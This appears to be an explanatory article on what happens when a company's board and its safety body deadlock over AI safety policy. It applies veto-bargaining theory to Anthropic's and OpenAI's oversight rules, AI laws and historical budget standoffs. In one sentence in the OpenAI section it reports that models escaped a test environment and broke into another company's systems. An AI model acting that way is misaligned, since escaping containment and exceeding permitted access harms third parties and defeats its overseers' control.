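# Default outcomes when a board and a safety body deadlock over AI safety policy

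## What happens when approving bodies cannot agree

A default outcome, which political scientists also call the reversion point, is what takes effect when the people who must agree on a decision fail to agree. It matters to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because a developer can require two bodies to approve changes to its safety policy, the document that sets which tests and protections its models need. These are the company's board of directors and a separate safety body, which might be a committee of the board, a trust or a council. Requiring both to approve guards the policy against a hasty or self-interested change by either one, but it also lets each block the other's proposals while the company has to keep operating.

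Suppose a company's safety policy covers models up to a certain level of skill at breaking into computer systems, and lists the tests and security measures required before their release. The company then trains a model that exceeds that level, so the policy has no rules for it. The board proposes to sell access to the model after a round of internal tests and to monitor how customers use it. The safety body proposes to keep the model inside the company until outside testers have examined it and the company has better protection against theft. Each body uses its power to reject the other's proposal.

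When the board and the safety body deadlock over a model, the default outcome is whatever the company's rules allow at that point, even if nobody wrote a rule with a deadlock in mind. Those rules determine whether staff can use the model and whether the sales team can sell it.

### Who can refuse, and who drafts

Both bodies in the example are veto players. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. A collective actor, such as a chamber of parliament, agrees by majority vote. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives the examples of Greece, where a new law needs only the vote of Parliament, and the United States, where it needs the House, the Senate and the President, or two-thirds majorities in both chambers. By this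 definition, an expert panel that the board must consult but may overrule is not a veto player.

A formal veto does not always make change harder. In Tsebelis's model, a veto player is "absorbed" if its preferences lie among those of the other veto players, because it then accepts any change that all the others prefer to the status quo. A French President from the same camp as the parliamentary majority makes it no harder to pass a measure, while one from the opposing camp makes it much harder. Likewise, a safety committee of directors who think like the rest of the board would never have occasion to use the veto that the company's bylaws gave it.

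Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences diverge. Tsebelis treats this stability as neither good nor bad, since whether people welcome it depends on whether they like the status quo. He calls this point a tautology and is surprised how often people ignore it. It is easy to ignore in AI safety too, where a second approving body sounds protective even if the policy it helps keep in place is a bad one.

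One body, the proposer, also has to draft the text for the vote, and the rules may give the other body more or less freedom to offer alternatives. The political economist Elinor Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, distinguished closed agenda rules, which limit the alternatives a group may consider, from open ones, which allow any feasible alternative. Under a closed rule, the safety body could only accept or refuse the board's draft. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, called the proposer the "setter" and tied the setter's problem to the reversion point, which is what the other side gets if it refuses, because what that side will accept depends on it.

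Deadlock is a state in which no proposal has the consent of every approving body. It can occur without an open refusal. *Veto Games* (Miller, 2000) describes a game between Congress and the President in which the old policy survives if the President successfully vetoes a bill or if Congress never passes one. Similarly, a board that is content with the default can keep it in place by not drafting new rules.

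### The status quo and the default outcome

The status quo is the policy in force now. Theorists often treat it as the same thing as the default. Miller, for instance, represents both as a single point on a line, the "status quo (or reversion) point". This works for most legislation, because a law without an end date continues until somebody changes it. But the two can differ for budgets, so they need separate names.

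United States federal spending is either mandatory or discretionary. Mandatory programs such as Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, remain in effect until Congress changes the law (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, 2014). Discretionary programs depend on periodic appropriations and receive nothing if the parties reach no new agreement (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, 2016). Twelve annual bills fund much of the government this way. Shortly before the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2025, Holland & Knight's *Government Shutdown Advisory* (2025) explained that funding would lapse on that date unless Congress passed those bills or a temporary measure. During a lapse, the Antideficiency Act generally bars agencies from spending (Congressional Research Service, *Automatic Continuing Resolutions*,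 2013). The default outcome for discretionary spending therefore differs from the status quo, because if Congress has not acted, an agency funded on September 30 may not spend for most purposes on October 1.

The two forms of default can also conflict within one program. *Disappropriation* (Lawrence, 2020) examines commitments that Congress wrote into permanent law and then failed to fund, which left the government owing payments it could not lawfully make. A safety policy could create the same problem if it permanently required outside testers to examine every model but left the board to renew the testing budget each year. If the board did not renew the budget, the testing requirement would remain in force without money to carry it out.

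Even without an expiry date, voting rules can make the default outcome differ from the status quo. In Ostrom's example, four members of a five-member county council split evenly on whether shops may sell liquor, and the chair can break the tie. Suppose sales are legal and the proposal is to ban them. If a tie preserves the status quo, sales stay legal when the chair abstains. If the council's rules let a tied proposal pass, the same votes and abstention ban sales, and the chair has to vote no to keep the present law.

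The old policy in the running example has no end date, so it continues. But it has no rules for the new model, so what the company may do during the deadlock depends on its presumption about conduct that no rule covers. Ostrom contrasts common-law systems, which in her description presume that people may do whatever no rule forbids, with Roman-law systems, which presume that most things are forbidden unless a rule permits them. On the first presumption, the company may sell the model at once, and both the board's proposal and the safety body's proposal would restrict what it may already do. On the second, the company may do nothing with the model, and both proposals would allow it to do more. The wording of the old policy could be the same in either case.

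### The second rule

Ostrom argues that every formula for a joint decision must include a "no agreement" condition, because whenever several participants must approve, they may fail to. Ostrom's example of unanimity is a bank's safe deposit box that opens only with two keys. The box is unusual in needing no written rule for disagreement, because the lock keeps it shut unless both keys are used. A written rule such as "the policy may change only with the consent of both bodies" has no such built-in default, so it leaves open what happens if they don't agree.

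She lists four types of lack-of-agreement rule:

1. The status quo continues. The old safety policy remains as it is.
2. Everything at stake falls to zero, so that no participant receives anything.
3. Chance decides. The company would toss a coin between the board's text and the safety body's.
4. An external rule, or an external decision maker, settles the matter.

Two of these need care when the subject is a safety policy. The fourth combines two arrangements that feel very different to the people bound by them. A formula fixed in advance leaves nobody any discretion, whereas an arbitrator or regulator has to be persuaded. The effect of the second depends on what falls to zero. When a budget falls to zero, most of the activity it paid for stops. A safety policy, however, mainly restrains activity. If permission to use a model falls to zero, work on the model stops. If the restrictions fall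 to zero, as they would if a policy expired with no replacement, the company could do as it liked within the law. An expiry date copied from budget practice could therefore have the opposite of its usual effect.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the choice among these rules matters. Ostrom describes 1979 laboratory experiments by Grether, Isaac and Plott in which committees had to divide airport landing slots by unanimous agreement. The committees differed only in what would happen if they failed to agree. Some would keep the existing allocation, others would get a random one, and others would have slots taken from the participants with the most and given to those with few or none, which Ostrom calls a Robin Hood rule. The default strongly determined what the committees agreed on. Landing slots are easy to divide and trade one at a time, while safety rules mostly are not, so the effect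 may differ in size in a boardroom. But the experiments are a reason to describe an institution's default as well as its consent requirement. Ostrom complains that very few theorists who write about unanimity state which no-agreement rule they have in mind, and she suspects that the unstated assumption drove many of their results.

The rule for what happens after a refusal can also change while the rule for who must approve stays the same. In Oregon, voters kept their say over school budgets, but the spending level that applied if they rejected one rose from a figure that was often zero or very low to at least the previous year's level (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, *The twilight of the setter?*).

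### Three decisions that can deadlock

"The policy" has so far covered three different decisions over which the board and the safety body can deadlock. A default written for one decision may be useless for another.

The first is amendment. The company needs a new chapter for models above the old level, both this one and later ones. If the bodies cannot agree on it, the existing text stays unchanged unless the rules provide otherwise.

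When the board and the safety body disagree about whether to approve a model under the existing policy, the outcome depends on how the policy defines consent. If both bodies must sign off on a release, the model is held back when either one refuses. If the safety body instead has a set period in which to object, and an objection needs a majority of its members, the release goes ahead when its members are too divided to reach that majority.

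When the two bodies disagree about what an existing rule means, there is no obvious default outcome, because employees still have to follow some reading of the text. Suppose the old level covers models that cannot "reliably" break into a well-defended network, and the new model succeeds in four attempts out of ten. The board considers this unreliable and so within the old rules, while the safety body considers it more than reliable enough to fall outside them. Neither wants to amend anything, at least officially. Any written rule can lead to such disputes. Ostrom quotes *The Federalist* as saying that all new laws remain more or less obscure until particular discussions and adjudications have fixed their meaning. Unless the rules name an interpreter, employees will probably follow the reading of whoever gives them instructions. Tsebelis expected something similar in government, where judges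 or bureaucrats may make law themselves if the political system cannot produce change. In a company, managers are best placed to do this.

Ostrom's framework helps to distinguish these by separating operational situations, in which people act under rules, from collective-choice situations, in which they make those rules. Approving a model is an operational decision, while amending the policy is a collective-choice one. In a note, she also cites the philosopher Hans Albert's view that a legal system needs secondary rules for identifying, modifying and adjudicating its primary ones. Modification corresponds to amendment, and adjudication to interpretation.

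The distinction matters in practice because a body that loses by one route may try another. Tsebelis recounts how a right-wing majority in the French Parliament tried to enact measures as government ordinances under President Mitterrand. Ordinances needed the President's signature, which he refused, so the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, over which he had no veto. A board that cannot amend the safety policy without the safety body has comparable options. It can approve the new model as a single exception, if the rules leave exceptions to the board, or it can declare that the model falls within the old level after all. A default that applies only to failed amendments does not cover either move.

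### Three candidate defaults

When a new model needs rules that do not yet exist, the company has three main options for what applies until the board and the safety body agree. It can keep the old policy in force. It can adopt a pause default, which stops specified work, such as further training or release. Or it can adopt a stricter-of-two default, which applies the more restrictive of the two bodies' proposals.

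In Ostrom's terms, keeping the old policy is a status quo rule, a pause reduces permission to do the specified work to zero, and the stricter-of-two default is an external rule that selects between texts the bodies wrote. In the running example, a pause on all use would leave the model idle on the company's servers. The stricter-of-two default would put the safety body's text into effect, so staff could work with the model but nobody could sell it. If the old policy stayed in place, the result would depend on the presumption about conduct that no rule covers.

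Members of Congress have proposed replacing one of these defaults, the funding lapse, with rules similar to the other two. The Congressional Research Service (1999) compared two bills that would have prevented lapses by continuing appropriations automatically. H.R. 853 would have funded activities at the prior year's level, and S. 558 at the lower of that level and the amount in the President's budget. The S. 558 formula compares one side's proposal with last year's figure, whereas a stricter-of-two default compares both sides' proposals.

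## What company rules and laws say about disagreement

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that name who must approve a safety decision. Those rules rarely specify what happens if a safety body refuses or never answers, so a reader often has to infer the default outcome from a single verb. If a company must "consult" a safety body, it can go ahead over that body's objection. If it needs the body's approval, it has to wait for an answer. If the body only has the power to stop the company, the company can go ahead until the body uses it.

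### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic has a board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes "in consultation with" the trust, so the trust cannot veto them.

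If the board rejects a change, the existing policy stays in force because it has no end date. It also stays in force if the chief executive and the officer propose nothing, because nobody else can propose changes under the policy. Trustees who wanted tighter rules would have to persuade those two people or work through the directors the trustees appoint.

Because only one body approves the policy, deadlock over its text is unlikely, and Anthropic has changed it often. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, dropping an earlier pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and revised it four more times by July. A company that can amend its policy this quickly is less likely to lack rules for a new model, but its board can also loosen the policy just as quickly.

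The trust has more power over some decisions about models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it considers them justified. Usually the chief executive and the officer approve the report, make the final decision on any development or release plans that follow from it, and then inform the board and the trust. Sometimes, though, "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models are less dangerous given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report, so the trust can veto it.

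Anthropic's policy has no clause on what happens if the board or the trust refuses. Silence from the trust does not count as approval, because the policy requires approval to be "explicit". Since the rule covers decisions to go ahead, the natural reading is that Anthropic may not go ahead based on that argument until both bodies agree, which would make a pause the unwritten default.

The approval rule would also have gaps. The board and the trust approve Risk Reports, which cover models that Anthropic has already released. If the trust refuses to approve a report on a model that customers are using, no clause requires Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic can also release a much more capable model between reports, as long as it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, and the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports. The board and the trust might therefore not vote until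 months after the release.

Managers may also be able to avoid the vote. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on interpretation, so the officer would decide whether marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a report. If the officer decides that the role is minor, the officer and the chief executive can approve the report themselves. After a refusal, they could redraft the report to rest on other arguments and decide that it no longer needs approval from the board and the trust. The policy doesn't forbid this, and it sets no deadline for the board and the trust to answer.

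Anthropic did write a rule for disagreement on a smaller question, which is when a Risk Report needs outside review. The company must obtain a review if the report covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and if the public version omits information that readers need to judge the overall risk. Under the policy, the second condition is met if any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust thinks the omissions are that serious. The trust can therefore trigger the review even if the other three disagree.

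Anthropic must also get the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, but only has to consult the board. These roles are reversed for amendments to the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave the trust this power in April, along with the right to request outside reviews itself. If the trust rejected every candidate, the required review could not take place, and the policy has no rule for what Anthropic could do in the meantime.

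### OpenAI's committee: approving or stopping

At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the company that develops and sells the models. The safety body is the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on terms that included the committee's powers.

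Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

When the committee gives a clear answer, the two powers have the same effect. They have opposite defaults when it does not.

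| What the committee does | If a release needs its approval | If it can only stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead |
| Objects | OpenAI holds the model back | OpenAI holds the model back |
| Does not answer, or splits evenly | OpenAI holds the model back | The release goes ahead |

The committee could split evenly, since O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel...*, described it as a panel of four. If it decides by majority, two members can block a decision. Decisions could also be delayed. All the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A shortage of time and staff slows releases if they need the committee's approval, but lets through models the committee has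 not examined if it can only stop releases.

The two powers also differ in who has to come forward with information. A company that needs approval has an incentive to give the committee whatever evidence it requests, while a committee that can only stop things has to learn of a problem before it can act. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. The models were still in testing, so a power over releases alone would not have helped, and the committee would have had to require safety measures during development.

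The California agreement has an explicit rule for one kind of disagreement. The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research access and other resources it reasonably needs, and if the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The agreement has no matching rule for a dispute over whether a model is safe. Its drafters may have thought none was needed, since a committee that can "require" measures has the last word whenever it acts, but that reasoning doesn't cover cases in which the committee doesn't act.

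### Conflicting accounts of the committee's power

Outsiders cannot tell whether a release needs the committee's approval, because OpenAI has not disclosed the contract. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) interprets the terms as approval rights, but notes that the agreement does not fully define them and that a nonpublic document from September 2024 apparently does. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the power to require safety measures and halt releases, but does not mention an approval right. The omission may mean little, because this was a press release and Not For Private Gain cites a paragraph of Delaware's formal statement as a source for the approval right.

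OpenAI's own descriptions of the committee mostly fit a power to stop releases. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported the same power in 2024 and added that the committee would oversee launches alongside the full board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a safety policy written before the restructuring, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee "provides oversight" of those decisions.

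OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the committee an even less certain role. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. The committee "may" oversee the resulting decisions, so under that wording a model can advance without the committee.

All of these accounts concern decisions about models. As for the text of the policy, OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee would approve a planned safety and security framework. If that promise still holds, the committee can veto at least one safety policy. The *Preparedness Framework* has the leadership approve safeguards and does not make clear whether the committee has this veto.

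Kolter described the power differently to O'Brien, saying that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than a requirement because the recipient can refuse it. He would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. Its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models many other times. Kolter also testified that the committee had met no pushback.

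The delays caused by questions are the more revealing part of this testimony because they mean someone was waiting for the committee to finish its review, as would happen if its approval were required. But a cooperative company might also wait voluntarily. Since OpenAI did not resist, the testimony cannot show what would have happened if it had.

### Rules that depend on a finding

Google DeepMind and Meta have relied on internal reviewers. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sent plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils for approval. Meta's framework of the same month gave the final judgment to senior decision-makers. Such reviewers can also disagree, but they work for the same executives, who can settle a dispute with an instruction, so the default is whatever the most senior person decides.

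Under Meta's framework, the company would not release a model that it rated "high" risk, and would stop developing one that it rated "critical". Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risks that remain after safeguards exceed acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce them enough. According to the framework, OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a capability threshold, as a precaution, because it could not rule this out.

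These rules prevent a company from releasing a model that it has already judged too dangerous. They don't resolve a deadlock, because the two sides will usually disagree about whether the model is too dangerous, as they do in the running example. Both sides could claim to be following a rule against releasing models with unacceptable risk.

### When the law enforces an old framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must review it at least once a year, update it as appropriate, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves each company to decide who approves the framework, so it has no rule for deadlock. But if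 the board and the safety body cannot agree on a new text, the published one still binds the company, and acting against it risks a penalty.

The duty to update a framework is less strict than the duty to comply with it. If a company's two bodies reviewed the framework but failed to agree on a change, the company could argue that it had met the annual requirement, since the law calls for updates only "as appropriate". If the company in the running example had published its old policy as its framework, it would have to keep applying the old tests to the models that the policy covers. Because the policy has no rules for the new model, selling that model might not break any published promise. The company would have to publish a report on the model by the time of release, but it would not need anyone's consent. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes duties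 similar to California's to publish, follow and review a framework.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about outdated frameworks. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess their framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, and to make any necessary update without undue delay. A new model that falls outside the existing rules would probably be a reason to reassess early. The code makes no exception for a company whose board and safety body disagree.

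Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks (large-scale dangers to the public) are acceptable. Under the code, they choose who decides this. If a company requires both the board and the safety body to decide, a deadlock means the model has to wait. If the company lets its managers decide, they can approve the model while the two bodies are still arguing about the policy.

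The two bodies may be arguing over a document that the law doesn't enforce. OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Not For Private Gain considers the legal document a watered-down version, pointing out, for instance, that it lacks the *Preparedness Framework*'s requirement to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical capability level. OpenAI presents the two frameworks as complementary.

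Either way, the division means that the law constrains the *Preparedness Framework* less. OpenAI committed to reviewing that document at least once a year and updating it if necessary. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months, and it still lacked safeguards for models at the critical level. This probably does not breach SB 53's review requirement, because OpenAI named a different document as its framework under that law. Anthropic makes a similar division. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and it uses separate frameworks to comply with laws such as SB 53.

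### What happened when Prussia had no default

No formal deadlock between a board and a safety body at an AI company is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the bodies meet in private and may settle a dispute by compromise without any public record. The effect of having no default outcome is easier to see in Prussia, where the king's government and the elected chamber of parliament failed to agree on a budget from 1862 to 1866.

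The Prussian constitution of 1850 required the budget to be set by law every year, and a law needed the agreement of the king and both chambers. It had no rule for a year in which they could not agree. In 1862 the government wanted money to enlarge and reorganize the army, and the liberal majority in the lower chamber removed it from the budget. The upper chamber rejected the amended budget and passed the government's original version, which the lower chamber would not accept, so Prussia had no lawful budget.

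King William I appointed Otto von Bismarck to lead the government. Bismarck argued that the constitution had a gap, because it required three parties to agree but gave none of them the power to force the others. Since the state could not stop functioning while they argued, he held that the king kept the authority to carry on. He told the chamber in January 1863 that when compromise fails, conflicts become questions of power, and whoever holds the power acts. The liberals replied that the constitution had no gap, because the government could not spend without a budget law.

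Both readings fit the text, but they led to opposite defaults. The liberals' reading left the government with no permission to spend, as in a United States funding lapse, while Bismarck's let it spend what it considered necessary. The question was never settled from the text, because the government controlled the officials, the treasury and the army, and kept spending.

It could afford to do so because the constitution did have a default for taxes. Existing taxes continued until a law changed them, so the chamber could refuse the budget but could not cut off the revenue. The government paid for the army reforms and fought a war against Denmark in 1864 without an approved budget. In September 1866, after Prussia had defeated Austria, the chamber voted 230 to 75 to approve the past spending retroactively. The vote ended the conflict but did not add a rule for future deadlocks.

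An AI company's managers are in a similar position to the Prussian government. They control the servers, the staff and the customer contracts, and older models keep bringing in revenue whatever happens to the policy. If the rules do not specify what the company may do during a deadlock, managers can interpret them as allowing the company to continue.

The comparison has limits because the Prussian chamber could not dismiss the king, whereas a board can dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit can also remove the company's directors, and California's attorney general can sue OpenAI if it breaks the restructuring agreement. But the power to dismiss may not settle a conflict. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned to the job within days.

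## How the default changes the bargain

Bismarck had little reason to compromise with the Prussian chamber, because his government could keep collecting and spending taxes without an agreement. A default can influence a negotiation this way even if it never takes effect. Each side compares an offer with what it would get by refusing, so changing the default changes which offers it will accept.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled this for local budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, has the sole right to propose a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. Voters will approve a budget larger than they want as long as they prefer it to the fallback, so a fallback that is worse for voters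 lets the official get a larger budget approved.

In one of their examples, a highway department asks voters to pay to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is in good condition, the voters will approve a modest replacement or none at all. If it is close to collapse, they will approve a far more expensive bridge than they would have chosen. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the condition of the old bridge would affect whether to build a new one, but not how large to make it.

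### The model step by step

The same reasoning works for two bodies that must agree on a policy. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, applied it to Congress and the President. Without the option to override a veto, the bargain has three steps:

1. The proposer offers a text, or offers nothing.
2. The other body accepts the text if it is at least as close to that body's ideal policy as the default outcome is.
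3. If the other body refuses, the default takes effect.

The proposer can predict the answer. Among the texts that the other body would accept, it therefore offers the one it likes best.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict the rules are for the new model in the running example. At 0 there are no rules, so the company may sell the model freely, and at 10 there is a complete pause. The board's ideal, selling access after internal tests, is at 3. The safety body's ideal, keeping the model inside the company until outsiders have tested it, is at 8. The numbers are only for illustration.

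Each side accepts any policy at least as close to its ideal as the default is. If its ideal is *p* and the default is *q*, it accepts policies between *q* and 2*p* − *q*. For the safety body that means between *q* and 16 − *q*, and for the board between *q* and 6 − *q*. Policies only run from 0 to 10, so any part of a range outside those limits is excluded.

With a default of 10, the safety body is 2 points from the default, so it accepts anything from 6 to 10. The board wants the rule as close to 3 as possible and offers 6. If the safety body drafts instead, the board is 7 points from the default and would accept any rule on the scale, so the safety body gets its ideal of 8. The same method gives the other results:

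| Default | Safety body accepts | Outcome if the board proposes | Board accepts | Outcome if the safety body proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 3 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 to 10 | 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 | 0 to 10 | 8 |

An old policy with no rules for the new model is at either 0 or 10, depending on what the company presumes about conduct that no rule covers. If the board drafts, that presumption determines whether the two bodies agree on 3 or 6.

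### The gridlock interval

When the default is 5, it makes no difference which body drafts the rule, because any stricter rule would be worse for the board and any looser rule would be worse for the safety body. The same is true of every default from 3 to 8, a range called the gridlock interval. The interval widens as the two bodies' ideals move apart. If the safety body's ideal were 10, every default from 3 to 10 would stay in place.

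Banks and Duggan (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, proved a more general version. In their model, each round has a randomly chosen proposer, and bargaining can continue forever. If everyone must consent and no alternative would make everyone better off than the default, the default is the only stable outcome, regardless of the number of issues. More meetings would not end a deadlock of this kind, because no text would make both bodies better off. Something else has to change, such as the evidence about the AI model, the membership of one body, or the default itself.

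Banks and Duggan also explain why some familiar ideas about bargaining don't apply well to policy. Much of the theory comes from a model where two people must divide a cake and get none of it until they agree. Failing to agree is then worse for both than any division, so both have a reason to settle. With a policy, usually at least one side is fairly content with the default. A company should therefore not assume that disagreement will hurt both its board and its safety body and so lead them to agree eventually.

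### What the right to draft is worth

Outside the gridlock interval, the right to draft the proposal can matter as much as the default. The two sides agree on a rule of 6 if the default is a pause and the board drafts, and also if the default is no rule and the safety body drafts. A pause default favors the safety body and a default of no rule favors the board, but in each case the other side's right to draft offsets that advantage.

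In this example, the value of drafting equals the distance from the default to the gridlock interval. With a default of 0, the agreed rule is 3 points stricter if the safety body drafts than if the board does. With a default of 10, the difference is 2 points, and with a default from 3 to 8 it is zero.

A proposer gains most from a default that the other side dislikes. Miller makes the same point about the presidential veto, which has little effect on legislation when the status quo is far from what the President wants but severely constrains Congress when the status quo is close to it. A safety body that cannot draft should therefore want a default close to its own ideal, which may not be the strictest one. If the board drafts, a default of 10 produces a rule of 6, but a default of 7 produces a rule of 7. A complete pause goes further than the safety body wants, so the board can use the safety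 body's wish to avoid a pause to get a weaker rule accepted.

This depends on the safety body disliking a pause. Its members might want outside testers to work with the model, for example, or might worry about the company's survival. If they are happy for the model to stay idle indefinitely, the board cannot use the pause against them. Anthropic's trust may face this question over Risk Reports that need its approval, since the company produces the reports and the trust can only approve or refuse them.

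Romer and Rosenthal noticed a similar problem with attempts to control government spending. In the 1970s, Congress considered bills meant to eliminate waste by making agencies justify their budgets from zero every five years. But if an agency drafts its own budget and legislators are unwilling to lose its program, a fallback of zero helps the agency ask for more. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a fallback above zero would control important budgets better, and proposed testing their theory on Oregon's school budgets.

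### Veto players and the proposer

Tsebelis's account of veto players starts from the winset, the set of outcomes that every veto player would accept in place of the status quo. In the example, if the default is 10, the winset runs from 6 to 10, because the board would accept any rule but the safety body would accept nothing below 6. The winset shows which agreements are possible, but predicting whether the bodies will agree on 6 or 8 also requires knowing who drafts the rule. *Veto Players* (2013), a textbook chapter, makes this point about the theory in general.

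In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) discusses agenda setters, the veto players who make take-it-or-leave-it proposals. He expects them to pick their favorite feasible outcome, and to have less influence when the winset is small. He notes that it doesn't matter who controls the agenda if no change is possible, which is the case with a default of 5. But he concentrates on how hard policy is to change, partly because observers often cannot identify the agenda setter's exact preferences.

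Michael Munger, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, complained that it ignores Romer and Rosenthal's model and their reversion point, although the connection is obvious. He also objected to the idea that an agenda setter has more power when its preferences are near the center, because this counts the luck of agreeing with others as power. He preferred to define power as the ability to change the outcome from what it would be without control of the agenda. The 3 points and 2 points that drafting is worth in the example roughly measure power in this sense.

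The treatment of the default matters more here than the complaint about credit. In a footnote, Tsebelis grants that "winset of the default outcome" would be more appropriate, but he keeps "status quo" because the default outcome is usually the status quo. As evidence he cites Herbert Doering's study of 541 bills in Western Europe, in which parliaments held a final vote between the bill and the status quo 73 percent of the time. Treating the default as the status quo is reasonable for parliaments, but not for a company whose policy has no rules for its newest model. The agenda setter is also easier to identify in a company whose rules name the people who propose changes.

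### Several issues and several offers

The bargain so far concerns one issue and one offer, but real safety policies cover many issues, which can break gridlock. Suppose the bodies use one scale for limits on release and another for security against theft. The board's ideal is 3 on both, the safety body's is 8 on both, and the default is 5 on both. If they negotiate each issue separately, nothing can change. But if the board cares twice as much about release as about security, and the safety body cares twice as much about security as about release, both gain from moving release to 4 and security to 6. Each body gains a point on the issue it cares about more and gives up a point on the other.

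Having more issues to decide can also strengthen the proposer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which an agenda setter makes a series of proposals and adapts each one to earlier votes. When the range of possible policies is rich enough, the setter gets her favorite outcome whatever the initial default. A board could not do this to a safety body that acts as one person, because that body could reject every proposal and keep the default. The board might do better if the safety body decides by majority and different members support each successive proposal.

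Cameron and McCarty report the political scientist David Primo's finding that, with one issue and full information, the proposer makes the same offer however many rounds are available, even if one side is more patient than the other. The safety body cannot improve on 6 by refusing it, because it would face the same default and the same proposer in the next round.

### Why bodies refuse deals they would both prefer

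Under full information, nobody ever uses a veto, because the proposer knows what the other side would refuse and doesn't offer it. Cameron and McCarty point out that the number of vetoes is therefore not a measure of how much power the veto gives. Likewise, the two formal delay requests in Kolter's testimony do not show whether OpenAI's committee is weak or strong. OpenAI's managers might have changed many other plans because they expected the committee to object.

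Actual vetoes usually need another explanation, most importantly private information. Suppose the default is a pause, the board drafts, and the board does not know whether the safety body's ideal is 8 or 9. A safety body at 8 accepts anything from 6 upward, but one at 9 accepts nothing below 8. The board can offer 8, which either would accept, and end up 5 points from its own ideal. Or it can offer 6 and end up 3 points from its ideal if the safety body accepts, or 7 if the safety body vetoes and the pause takes effect. On average, offering 6 is better for the board if it thinks the chance of facing the stricter body is below one half.

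If the board gambles and the safety body's ideal turns out to be 9, the model stays idle. Unlike gridlock, this deadlock occurs even though both bodies would have preferred a rule of 8.5 to the pause. Cameron and McCarty show that vetoes become more likely as the expected distance between the two sides' ideals grows.

The safety body could announce its ideal, but the board has reason to doubt the announcement. A safety body whose ideal is 8 gets a rule of 6 if it tells the truth, but a rule of 8 if it convinces the board that its ideal is 9. In the models that Cameron and McCarty review, threats and other statements can therefore reveal some, but not all, of what a veto player wants.

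The chance of a second offer gives the safety body another reason to refuse. Suppose that after a refusal there is an even chance that the board will offer 8, and otherwise the pause continues. A safety body whose ideal is 8 will end up an average of 1 point from that ideal if it refuses. It will therefore accept a first offer of 7 but refuse 6.5, even though it prefers 6.5 to the pause. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. They expect tougher bargaining over important bills, which are more likely to return after a veto. Rules for a company's most capable model would probably return to the agenda too.

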